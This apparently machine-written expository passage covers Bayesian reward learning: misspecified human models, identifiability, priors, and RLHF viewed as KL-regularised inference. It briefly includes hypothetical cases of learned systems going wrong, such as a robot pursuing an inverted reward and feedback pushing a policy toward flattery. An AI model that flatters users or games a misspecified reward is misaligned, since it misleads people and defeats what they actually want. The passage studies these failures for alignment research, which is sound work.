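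With error-free feedback, the two description-based types generally trained the best agents, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Descriptions also withstood noise best, while rewards learned from ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward. But the simulated descriptions had an advantage, because each one supplied the average true reward for its group. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such feedback from people would be difficult. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, especially with corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences.

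Averaging the predictions of six reward models, one trained on each type, matched the best single type in one running task but did no better than the average single type in a walking task. Giving more weight to models that were more certain did not reliably help. In a preliminary test, every pair of types without corrections did better than either type alone, but including corrections, the weakest type, tended to lower the score.

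This noise was random and separate for each item, so much of it could average out over 10,000 items, unlike an error that affects every item in the same way.

### Errors that several sources share

Suppose the householder loses only the tea in a spill, but wrongly believes that the rug causes a spill half the time, when it really causes one a fifth of the time. They then value the rug route at −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4 and the hall route at 8. With β = 1, they take the hall 98% of the time.

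The robot knows the real risk and considers two rewards. Under the true one, the rug is worth 7, so the householder should take the hall 73% of the time. Under the wrong one, each spill loses an extra 15 points for the mess, so the rug is worth −1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 4, and this reward predicts the householder's behaviour exactly.

After five demonstrated trips through the hall, the odds are 4.4:1 in favour of the wrong reward. The robot then asks the householder five times which route it should take, and the householder says the hall each time, which raises the odds to 19:1. The robot has the right β, but both kinds of evidence favour the wrong reward because the same false belief produced them.

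Asking the householder to compare two recorded trips could expose the error. Ghosal and colleagues note that people's beliefs about what an action will cause affect their demonstrations but not their comparisons of finished trips. The robot could show one recording in which the tea spills on the rug and another in which it makes six moves without delivering anything. Under the true reward, the spill is worth −1 and the six moves −6, so the householder prefers the spill 99% of the time. Under the wrong reward, the spill is worth −16, so that answer would be extremely unlikely. One such answer would easily outweigh the other ten. But recordings can't correct a false belief about something they don't show, such as how fast tea cools in the hall.

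Hong and colleagues saw a similar mistake when a learner drew inferences from real people. Ten participants tried to land a simulated spacecraft, and the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumes skilled piloting could mistake this for a wish to land closer to the centre. The learner inferred the pad's position more accurately as the researchers moved the assumed model closer to how people actually flew.

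### Options the person did not consider

The learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from, as with the locked hall door earlier. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

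In simulations with demonstrations, some menu errors did no harm on average. Suppose the person would choose the same option from the real menu as from the assumed one, and the two menus are just as likely to be swapped. Every case where the error does harm is then matched by an equally likely case where it helps, and Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero.

The worst errors occurred when the person did not have the best option and the robot's list of the person's options left out some they did have. Suppose both routes open to the person cross lava, and they choose the one with slightly less. If the robot's list leaves out the other route but includes shorter, safer ones the person could not take, the choice looks like the worst available, and the robot infers that the person likes lava and long trips. The average loss in such cases was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when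 the list included every option the person had.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming, when in doubt, that the person had a larger set of options. This makes the worst errors less likely, but it would not help in the peanut example, where the robot already assumed too many options. Comparisons mostly avoid the problem because the person sees both options.

### Sources that conflict

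Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. Perhaps she wants to impress her friends, or perhaps she gives in to temptation. Suppose the learner also considers pasta, with an equal prior on all three:

| | Toast | Cake | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of what she says | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
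| Likelihood of what she chooses | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Posterior | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

Neither source supports pasta, but pasta wins because each source counts against it less strongly than against the option the other source supports. The result depends almost entirely on the smallest likelihoods, which are the hardest to estimate.

The low overall probability of the evidence is a warning sign in this case. Averaged over the three hypotheses, it is only 0.0002, whereas it would have been 0.32 if both sources had pointed to toast. The odds form of Bayes' rule cancels this number, so a learner that looks only at odds will miss the conflict. The rug example has no such warning sign, because the wrong reward makes all ten signals highly probable.

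### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to treat β as unknown and infer it along with the reward, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did. Suppose the learner in the two-point comparison considers β = 0.5 and β = 5 equally likely. The first answer then shifts the odds by a factor of 6.4 instead of 22,000. If the second answer contradicts the first, the probability of β = 5 falls to about 0.02%.

This works because an unreliable person contradicts themselves, but a person with a false belief may be perfectly consistent. In the rug example, the true reward with β = 4 predicts the same behaviour as the wrong reward with β = 1, so observing more trips of the same kind can't show which is right. The designer also has to fix the scale of the reward first. Calibrating on known rewards avoids this, but Ghosal and colleagues needed 20 extra pieces of each type of feedback to do it. Calibration also assumes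 that people pursue an assigned reward as reliably as their own.

Another option is to discount the evidence by raising its likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × P(D | R)^η

With η = 0.1, the factor of 22,000 becomes 2.7. Discounting works particularly well for repeated evidence. For the answer that a software fault saved five times, η = 1/5 gives exactly the right posterior. But discounting also weakens good evidence, so with η = 0.1 the learner needs ten times as much of it. Discounting also can't change the direction of an error. It reduces the 19:1 odds in the rug example to 1.3:1, but a hundred signals in favour of the hall would bring them back to 19:1.

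The designer still has to choose η. The closest experimental support is for lowering β instead. For short-sighted demonstrators, Ghosal and colleagues found that assuming β = 0.5 brought the learner closer to the fitted version than assuming β = 1 did, while assuming β = 5 made the learner worse. The two adjustments are not equivalent, because a lower β also changes how large a difference in reward the learner infers from consistent choices.

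When sources conflict, the learner can widen its posterior over reward functions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts with two reward functions inferred from different sources. It simulates behaviour that pursues each one, mixes the two kinds of behaviour in a random proportion and infers a single reward function that explains the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a range of reward functions. Acting on any of them earns at least as much true reward, on average, as acting on the worse of the original two.

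A wider posterior can give the agent less guidance on how to act. In a simulated kitchen, flour can be made into pasta, or into dough for cake or toast. One source strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both mildly favour pasta. MIRD considers only cake and toast, so the agent makes dough and can no longer make pasta. A wider version allows each source to be wrong about each food separately, so the agent leaves the flour alone. This keeps pasta possible but produces no food until the agent learns more.

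Widening also depends on the sources disagreeing. If both original rewards lead to the same bad behaviour, every reward that MIRD produces does too. To handle an error that both sources share, the learner has to treat the false belief as a second unknown, as with the dark recordings in the earlier example. The designer must think of the belief in advance and find evidence that is unaffected by it, because behaviour alone cannot distinguish a bias from a preference without some assumption about people.

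## How the choice of prior changes the answer

Whatever the data cannot settle, the prior has to. How much this matters depends on whether the competing hypotheses predict different data.

Suppose the designer gives odds of 9:1 that the householder cares only about speed, not spills. Each trip through the hall is three times as likely if the householder minds spills. Two trips make the odds even, and ten make them 6,561:1 in favour of minding spills. Starting from even odds, ten trips would make them 59,049:1, but the robot would behave the same way in both cases.

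Suppose there are two possible explanations for avoiding the rug. Under the first, the householder wants a full cup, as in the original task, so crossing the rug earns 9 without a spill and −1 with one. Under the second, the householder dislikes walking on the rug but is content with half a cup, so crossing earns 7.5 without a spill and 5 with one. If one crossing in five causes a spill, the rug is worth 7 on average under both explanations, and the hall is worth 8. The Boltzmann model therefore gives every demonstrated route the same probability under both, so prior odds of 9:1 between them would still be 9:1 after a million trips.

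Those odds start to matter when someone buys a cup with a lid. Without spills, the rug is worth 9 on the first explanation and 7.5 on the second, while the hall is still worth 8. The robot should switch to the rug only if the first explanation is right.

Asking the householder to compare finished trips could distinguish the two explanations. A householder with β = 1 would choose a finished rug trip without a spill over a finished hall trip 73% of the time under the first explanation and 38% under the second. Enough of these answers would outweigh any prior that gives both explanations some probability. Identifiability therefore depends on the kind of data as well as on the reward.

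### What unlimited data leave open

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two rewards give the data exactly the same distribution, no method can tell them apart from those data alone. Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from choices over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which had long been very high and had varied little. Economists could not infer directly from past behaviour how car buyers would respond to a lower tax, so they estimated the buyers' preferences and simulated their response.

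Some ambiguities are easy to see: doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to the total for every trip, leaves the best policy unchanged. But adding a constant to the reward for every move can change the best policy when trips vary in length. With an extra 2 per move, the tea robot would gain by making extra moves.

Potential shaping is less obvious. It assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each state and changes the reward to

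R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

States that end the task have a potential of zero. Suppose the hall has a potential of 5 and every other state has 0. Entering the hall then earns 4 instead of −1, and going from there to the desk earns 4 instead of 9. The trip still earns 8 in total, but someone reading the new reward might think the householder enjoys being in the hall.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data leave open when the learner has an unlimited amount of them, knows the environment and has the right model of the person:

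| Data | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| The complete set of best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Boltzmann demonstrations with a known β | Shaping, how an action's reward is divided among its chance outcomes, and rewards in places nobody can reach |
| Boltzmann comparisons of complete trips with a known β | Shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and rewards in places nobody can reach |
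| Boltzmann comparisons of any parts of trips with a known β | Only the rewards for impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trips | At least the scale, the same kind of shaping, and rewards in places nobody can reach |

If β is unknown, the Boltzmann data leave the scale open too.

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data has the same best policy in the environment where the agent will work. Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues studied meet this condition when the environment is fixed. Error-free comparisons do not, because they reveal only the order of the outcomes. Whether the penalty for each move is 1 or 3, a householder ranks a clean rug trip first, a hall trip second and a spill last. But the hall is the better choice when the penalty is 1, by 8 to 7, and the rug is better when it is 3, by 5 to 4. If the householder made Boltzmann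 mistakes, their frequency would reveal how far apart the outcomes are in value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a reward can depend on an action's outcome, even perfect knowledge of Q\* can leave the action's average reward completely undetermined wherever the outcome probabilities change. In the tea task, a clean crossing could be worth any number x, provided that a spill is worth 35 − 4x, because the average is then always 7. Once the cup has a lid, only x matters, and it can't be inferred from the old behaviour. The designer could rule this out by letting rewards depend only on the state and action, but that is itself an assumption about what people care about.

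Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources with different gaps leave less ambiguity together than either does alone. They also warn that most sources have similar gaps within one environment, so data from several environments may help more.

### Wants and planning

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) describes another ambiguity, which may remain even if the learner watches someone in many environments. The paper represents a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner stands for all the person's skills, habits and mistakes. The learner wants to know R but can observe only the resulting policy, p(R).

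Their argument starts by giving the learner everything that observation could provide, namely complete knowledge of what the person would do in every situation. Even then, every reward function remains possible, because some planner would turn it into the observed policy. Three pairs are especially easy to construct:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
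| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

Any sensible explanation of the behaviour also has an opposite that fits equally well. If a planner p given the reward R produces the behaviour, so does a planner that is given −R and flips its sign before applying p. A householder who always brings the tea through the hall may want it delivered and plan well, or may want it never to arrive and always choose the actions that serve that goal worst. A robot that accepted the second explanation and planned well would earn 1 for every move and lose 10 for delivering the tea, so it would carry the tea around the house until time ran out.

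In the Boltzmann model, choices distinguish a reward R from −R only if we assume that β is positive. The probabilities in a single choice depend only on the product of β and the reward, so R with β = 1 gives the same probabilities as −R with β = −1. If a designer's prior odds in favour of a positive β are 99:1, watching more such choices will not change those odds.

Under this uncertainty, any policy can have large regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy. Mindermann and Armstrong draw on an earlier theorem, which shows that every policy has, under some reward, at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

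### Whether simplicity can decide

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A typical simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of length.

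A pair that fits the behaviour can't be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. The three pairs in the table need only the policy and a few extra instructions, so they are nearly as simple as a fitting pair can be. Reversing a sensible pair also takes only a few instructions, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Both results hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. Mindermann and Armstrong also extend the argument to measures of simplicity that count running time.

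They then argue that a sensible pair is more complex than the simplest ones because it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and even one person's can change. This suggests that a policy does not determine which actions count as mistakes.

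Mindermann and Armstrong present this last step as a conjecture, and it can be challenged. A sensible pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce an equally complex policy. If people are built as planners pursuing rewards, a program for one of the three simple pairs might have to contain the sensible pair plus a few more instructions, which would make it longer. Physics also has degenerate theories, such as a law stating that exactly the observed events happen, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless there.

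One reply is that a physicist wants to predict events, whereas this learner can already predict everything the person will do. The learner still has to work out which behaviour reflects what the person wants and which is a mistake, and the shortest program for a human brain may not contain that distinction.

The reversed pair is a problem even without the conjecture. A simplicity prior can still strongly favor one of two pairs that are "about as simple", since a difference of 10 bits gives prior odds of about 1,000:1. But another programming language might make the reversed pair shorter by 10 bits, and Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that no one has settled which languages are reasonable.

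### Assumptions about mistakes and statements

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that observations alone cannot supply these assumptions. They do not think the problem is hopeless, because many assumptions lie between assuming that people make only random mistakes, which is too strong, and assuming only simplicity, which is too weak.

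A learner could start with a model of random mistakes and adapt it to the systematic mistakes it sees. This assumes that people are close to rational, and might work well if they are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Shah and colleagues (2019) that learned the model of behaviour and the reward in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties. The prior could instead favour planners that can earn high reward for many different reward functions. An anti-rational planner would do badly for almost all of them. This prior assumes that people are usually competent at getting what they want.

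People can also say what they want. Suppose the prior odds are 9:1 that the householder wants the tea delivered rather than never to arrive, and the householder says, "I want tea at my desk." If people's statements about their wants are true 90% of the time, whether they act for or against those wants, the odds rise to 81:1. But someone who acts against their wants might also misstate them 90% of the time. The statement would then be equally likely under both hypotheses, and the odds would stay at 9:1.

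The argument therefore also applies to statements, because speaking is a kind of behaviour, and complete knowledge of someone's policy already includes everything they would say. To infer what someone wants from what they say, the learner needs a further assumption about how the two are related.

This assumption is easier to accept than a detailed theory of human error. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share assumptions of this kind. With such an assumption, an AI can use the statement "I cross the rug out of laziness, and I wish I didn't" to identify a mistake that it could not identify from the trips alone.

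People can be sincere and still wrong about what they want, and the order of questions can change how they describe their values. Studying the brain would add evidence beyond behaviour, but someone would still have to decide which brain activity counts as wanting.

### Uniform over what?

A designer with no strong opinion might choose a uniform prior, but the answer depends on what it is uniform over. Suppose the robot can serve tea in three ways, which score differently on speed and steadiness:

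| Option | Speed | Steadiness |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 |
| Steady | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The reward is a weighted sum of the two features, with weights w₁ and w₂. Only the direction of the vector (w₁, w₂) affects which option is best, so the designer spreads the possible directions evenly around a circle.

The compromise is best when 0.6(w₁ + w₂) is greater than both w₁ and w₂. This requires both weights to be positive and w₂/w₁ to lie between 2/3 and 3/2. The directions of (w₁, w₂) that meet this condition run from 33.7° to 56.3°, which is 6.3% of the circle. Each of the other two options is best for 46.9% of it. A uniform prior over the three options would give the compromise a probability of one third.

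Suppose some evidence is five times as likely if the compromise is best as if either other option is best. The probability that the compromise is best then rises to 71% under the prior over options, but only to 25% under the prior over directions. Excluding negative weights from the prior over directions would raise the compromise's starting probability to 25%, still below the 33% it has under the prior over options.

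A common prior for Markov decision processes makes every value between −1 and 1 equally likely for each reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proves that, in some environments, this prior makes certain policies more probable than others before the learner sees any demonstrations.

One proposed prior treats policies equally. It limits the values that reward functions lead to and the differences in value between actions, rather than the rewards themselves. The learner then averages all the reward functions within these limits that fit the expert's behaviour. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the rescaled average is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action in each state the expert visited. In a state the expert never visited, every action gets the same reward, 1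 divided by the number of actions.

In the visited states, this is the second reward in Mindermann and Armstrong's table, which rewards doing whatever the person does. It leads to a best policy in the original environment, but it doesn't explain why the expert acted that way. In one test, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the movement actions, so the action for moving left moved the agent right. Their method still favoured repeating the expert's actions as much as possible.

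Lazzati and Metelli use this prior to avoid favouring one policy over another when nothing else is known. They do not claim that real experts' rewards come from it. A prior that is neutral between policies in one environment may favour some policies in a new one, so the designer still has to decide in which environment the prior should be neutral.

### Priors that share information

A Gaussian prior is a bell curve of probability centered on a best guess for each unknown weight. The narrower the curve, the less a given measurement changes the estimate. Suppose the guess is 0 and a measurement with a noise variance of 1 gives 4. The posterior mean is 2 if the prior variance is 1, but only 0.8 if it is 0.25.

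A Gaussian process extends this idea to a whole reward function by giving similar situations correlated rewards. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) describes using Gaussian processes to infer rewards from demonstrations. If the prior gives two rugs rewards with a mean of 0, equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, learning that one has a reward of −5 changes the estimate for the other to −4. This helps if the householder feels the same way about both rugs, but someone has to choose the measure of similarity.

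A hierarchical prior shares information between people or tasks without assuming that they all have the same reward. Suppose a robot starts by treating every proportion of households that mind spills as equally likely. If 8 of the first 10 households mind, the probability it assigns to the eleventh minding is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%. It would then need more evidence to learn the preferences of an unusual household than those of a typical one.

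Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, tested a hierarchical prior of this kind. They randomly generated 20 related tasks, each with its own reward, and simulated a 50-step demonstration of each. The hierarchical model produced better policies than a model that assumed one shared reward. Its advantage grew with the number of demonstrations, while the shared-reward model slowly got worse. The test favoured the hierarchical model because the tasks came from the same kind of hierarchy that it assumed.

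Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also proposed a prior on how far the demonstrator's policy falls short of the best one. The learner first infers which policies the demonstrator might be following, then works out how much each would lose under every candidate reward. Rewards that imply large losses get less probability. They consider this more natural than assuming a Boltzmann formula. The method was also more efficient when demonstrations were long, although the calculation itself took longer.

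Other priors apply directly to policies. If the designer represents policies as programs and halves the prior probability for each extra bit, "always use the hall" gets a higher prior probability than a policy with a different route for each day of the week. The result depends on the programming language, since a language with a built-in calendar could make the second program much shorter.

A designer may also assume that the expert knows something the learner does not. In an experiment in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, an expert took a penalized route only when a better one was unavailable, which was 90% of the time. A learner that ignored whether the better route was available mistook the expert's frequent use of the penalized route for a preference. A learner that inferred availability from the expert's actions learned a reward that produced a policy as good as one trained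 on the true reward.

### A prior for exploration

The same work gives an example of a prior that demonstrations cannot correct. One of two doors hides gold worth 10 and the other hides a tiger worth −100. The expert knows which is which and always opens the door with the gold. The agent doesn't know, but it can listen for the tiger, which lowers its reward by 1. If the agent copies how often the expert opens each door, it opens one at random and averages −45 before discounting. If listening always reveals where the tiger is, the agent can earn about 9 by listening once and then opening the other door.

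The expert never listens, so more demonstrations cannot show how much the householder, or anyone else, would mind the delay. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, the designer therefore sets the exploration prior by identifying the states where exploration is allowed and giving them an expected reward of k times the maximum, with k below 1. A higher k makes exploration more attractive.

In tests with uncertain listening, the agent listened more and found the gold more often as k approached 1, but at exactly 1 it could listen forever. In a larger grid-world with image inputs, an agent with no exploration prior initially chose a door at random. A middle range of values produced about as much exploration as a hand-written reward, while values outside that range produced too much or too little.

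The agent found a suitable policy for whichever prior it received, so the designer still had to choose k. The experiments also gave the agent information about which states it could explore and an exact method for inferring the hidden facts, but real tasks would rarely provide either.

### Ethical principles in the prior

*Embedding Ethical Priors into AI Systems* proposes putting ethical principles into the prior. A principle such as honesty would make some policies or rewards more probable before the system saw any feedback. This could help where demonstrations are scarce and settle questions that no available data can answer.

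One objection is that the system must still learn from data what the principles mean. "Be honest" does not specify a probability for each possible answer to a grieving relative or a surprised birthday guest. If the system learns these probabilities from examples, its prior is a posterior from earlier data and can contain the same mistakes. The proposal could still be useful, since carefully collected examples could be better than the feedback that comes later, but the resulting prior would still need to be checked.

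Enough feedback can override a principle built into the prior. Suppose the prior makes an honest policy 1,000 times as probable as a flattering one. Ten independent pieces of feedback that each favour flattery by 2:1 would multiply the odds of flattery by 1,024, making the flattering policy slightly more probable. The designer could prevent this by giving the flattering policy a prior probability of zero, but then no feedback could correct the designer's definition of flattery if it mistakenly included ordinary politeness.

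Mindermann and Armstrong's argument supports part of the proposal. A learner needs some normative assumptions, and it is better to state them openly than to hide them in a formula. Their argument does not show which ethical principles to choose or how much weight to give them.

### Language models as a source of priors

A language model's training text contains much about what people usually want, so a designer can ask the model to suggest a reward. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write reward functions as code. An evolutionary search repeatedly revises the programs and keeps those that better explain an expert's demonstrations. In tests with simulated robots, grid-world instructions and phone tasks, the method produced accurate rewards that led to strong policies.

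The language model in GRACE acts like a prior because rewards it is unlikely to write have little chance of being selected, although GRACE does not calculate a Bayesian posterior. The designer can read the reward's code and notice, for instance, that it rewards the robot for entering the hall instead of delivering the tea. It is harder to judge how strongly the language model favoured that reward, since there is no explicit prior to inspect or adjust.

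*Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses a language model's reward more directly. It keeps that reward fixed and learns a correction to add to it from preferences:

learned reward = reward from the prior + learned correction

On a set of robot-arm tasks called Meta-World, the language model's reward was the best of the three priors tested. On simulated walking tasks, it led to slower learning than a simple reward for keeping the body upright. The model correctly identified forward speed, posture and height as important, but combined them in a way that rewarded staying still. The correction had to cancel that mistake before the robot could learn to walk.

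Here, preferences could reveal the mistake because they included evidence about movement. A similar mistake about a situation missing from the comparisons would remain. Recognising the relevant features is also easier than weighing them correctly, so a reward from a language model still needs testing even if it looks plausible.

### Testing sensitivity to the prior

A designer can test how much the prior matters by repeating the inference with several reasonable priors and comparing the resulting policies. Comparing only the rewards could be misleading, since shaping can make two rewards look very different without changing the best action.

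Suppose the hall is the better choice if the householder minds spills, and worse by the same amount if the householder cares only about speed. The robot should then choose the hall when the householder is more likely to mind spills than to care only about speed. Observing one hall trip multiplies the odds that the householder minds spills by 3, so the robot should choose the hall if the prior odds were above 1:3. If the designer considers any prior odds from 1:4 to 1:2 reasonable, the right choice after one trip depends on the prior. After a second hall trip, the odds are at least 9:4 across this range, so the robot should choose the hall in every case.

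The designer can then simulate more data of the same kind. If the different priors begin to lead to the same answer, collecting more of that data may be enough. If they do not, as with the rug and the half-full cup, the designer needs a different kind of evidence. Testing the policies in changed environments is important because the hall is the best route under both explanations as long as the cup has no lid.

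Examining the prior before adding any data is also useful. The designer can draw thousands of rewards from it, find the best policy for each and count how often each policy comes out best. In the three-option example, this would show that the compromise is best in only 6.3% of draws from the apparently neutral prior.

The exploration experiments in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* include a simple version of this test. By varying k, they show that the designer does not need to know the exact reward for exploring, but does need to choose it from the right range. Comparison with a hand-written reward made it possible to identify that range. A designer without such a reward could find where the robot's behaviour changes, but would need to ask people which behaviour they want.

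## Language models: a trained policy as prior, judgements as evidence

A language model learns a lot about how people answer questions before anyone tells it which answers are good. Chatbot developers therefore start from a trained policy and adjust it using people's judgements, without writing down a prior over rewards. The usual method resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, but its target policy has the form of a prior multiplied by evidence.

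### The usual training sequence

The model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Llama 3, for example, learned from more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Zeng and colleagues. Supervised fine-tuning, a form of behavioural cloning, then trains the model on demonstrations to produce the starting policy π₀.

Next, a reward model r learns from people's comparisons of answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula. In the last stage, reinforcement learning changes the policy. For a given prompt, it tries to maximise

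J(π) = E[r(x)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a complete answer drawn from the policy π, and λ is the KL weight. People usually call the last two stages reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, if one answer scores higher than all the others, the best policy is to give that answer every time. They call this distribution collapse. Even with a perfect reward model and unlimited exploration, every request for a poem about the sea would get the same poem.

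### Prior times evidence

Adding the penalty turns the task into Bayesian inference. To see why, write the two parts of J as one sum over answers:

J(π) = −λ Σₓ π(x) log { π(x) / [π₀(x) exp(r(x)/λ)] }

The terms in square brackets do not add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, gives a proper policy:

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

Substituting this into the sum gives

J(π) = λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π\*)

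The first term is the same for every π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward.

With three possible answers, the result looks like this:

| Answer | π₀ | Reward | π\* with λ = 1 | π\* with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
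| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

With λ = 1, leaving the policy unchanged gives J = 0.40. Always answering C gives a reward of 2 but a penalty of log 10 ≈ 2.30, so J = −0.30. The best policy gives J = 0.68.

No one can compute Z for a real chatbot, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning approximates π\* instead. The last formula for J shows that every increase in J reduces KL(π ‖ π\*), the policy's divergence from π\*. This training is therefore a kind of variational inference, the method that *MAVRL* used for rewards.

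Korbak and colleagues see a practical benefit in separating the choice of target from the method of reaching it. A developer could also approximate a target by sampling from π₀ and discarding unacceptable answers, without further training. If a chatbot behaves badly, the developer can check whether π\* was the wrong target and whether the method failed to get close to it.

### Is the reward really evidence?

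In earlier sections, a posterior of 37% meant that the learner was 37% confident in a hypothesis about what people want. Here the posterior is over answers, so 37% for answer C means that the chatbot gives that answer 37% of the time. This could be the right policy even if the developer is certain about the rewards.

Korbak and colleagues describe a case in which the Bayesian reading is exact. Let r(x) be the logarithm of the probability that answer x is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is that probability and, with λ = 1, π\* is the distribution of the starting model's answers given that they are inoffensive. If readers would accept answers A, B and C with probabilities 20%, 50% and 90%, π\* assigns them probabilities of 0.42, 0.30 and 0.27. A developer could get the same proportions by showing each sampled answer to a random reader and keeping it only if the reader accepts it.

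Ordinary reward models do not have this meaning, because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the first table makes exp(r) equal to 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and subtracting 5 makes it 0.007, 0.018 and 0.05. Either set could be acceptance rates, and π\* is the same for both. So exp(r/λ) is not the measured probability of any observation. The real observations are the comparisons, and training the reward model already used their likelihoods to estimate r.

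Rewards for mathematics and programming often come from an automatic check instead of a reward model. One scheme that Zeng and colleagues describe gives 2 points for an answer that matches the known solution and −1.5 for one that does not. With λ = 1, these rewards multiply the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by 33. The check is objective, but the designer's choice of points determines the factor of 33.

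The choice of λ raises a similar problem. Halving λ squares every factor, so in the example with readers, λ = 0.5 gives 0.18, 0.31 and 0.51. That is correct if two independent readers accepted the answer, but it counts the evidence twice if only one did. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view currently offers limited guidance on such settings, so developers have to tune λ by experiment.

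They also mention a pattern that the Bayesian view had yet to explain. In earlier experiments, the expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from π₀ during training. The formula for π\* partly explains this. If the rewards of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, π\* earns σ²/λ more than π₀ and has a KL divergence of σ²/(2λ²) from it. The gain is therefore σ√(2 KL), which matches the observed pattern. But this derivation compares finished policies with different values of λ, and a policy partway through training need not match any of them.

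The most serious gap is that π\* is computed as if the reward model r were exact, so ten comparisons and ten million lead to the same policy if they produce the same r. A reward model can also hide disagreement among the people who supplied the comparisons. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

When people disagree, their judgements can even cancel out. In an example equivalent to one from Zeng and colleagues, one person prefers C to A to B, a second prefers B to C to A, and a third prefers A to B to C. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same reward, so π\* equals π₀ and the chatbot behaves as though nobody had expressed a preference.

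*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes a more literal form of conditioning, which starts during pretraining. The model learns from text paired with a score for how well it fits human preferences, so it can later generate text conditioned on a good score. This produced better alignment and more resistance to adversarial prompts than the other pretraining methods compared. Using feedback from the start also tended to work better than using it only in fine-tuning.

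### What the penalty does for diversity

In 2022, Korbak and colleagues argued that the KL penalty explains how a trained model keeps the fluency and diversity of the original. The formula supports the weaker claim that the penalty prevents total collapse. How much diversity remains depends on λ and on the size of the reward differences. In the first table, every answer keeps some probability for any λ above zero, but with λ = 0.2 the chatbot gives answer C 99% of the time.

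A model may also lose diversity because it cannot represent π\* exactly. Suppose π\* gives 49.5% probability to each of two good answers and 1% to a bad one, and a model can only give the first answer every time or give all three equally often. KL(π ‖ π\*) is 0.70 for the single answer and 0.91 for the even spread, so reinforcement learning favours the single answer.

Supervised fine-tuning on samples from π\* would minimise the divergence in the other direction, KL(π\* ‖ π). This is infinite for a policy that never gives the second good answer, so training would produce the even spread, which gives the bad answer a third of the time. Zeng and colleagues call this tendency mode covering and the earlier one mode seeking. Real language models are far more flexible than this one, so the effect should be smaller, but the direction of the divergence still influences which errors they make.

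### Comparison with the prior exp(αV)

RLHF swaps the roles that demonstrations and rewards play in Syed and Schapire's method, but the two methods are closer than this suggests. In a task with one decision and n demonstrations, let f be the observed frequencies of the actions. Dividing Syed and Schapire's objective by α and dropping a constant leaves

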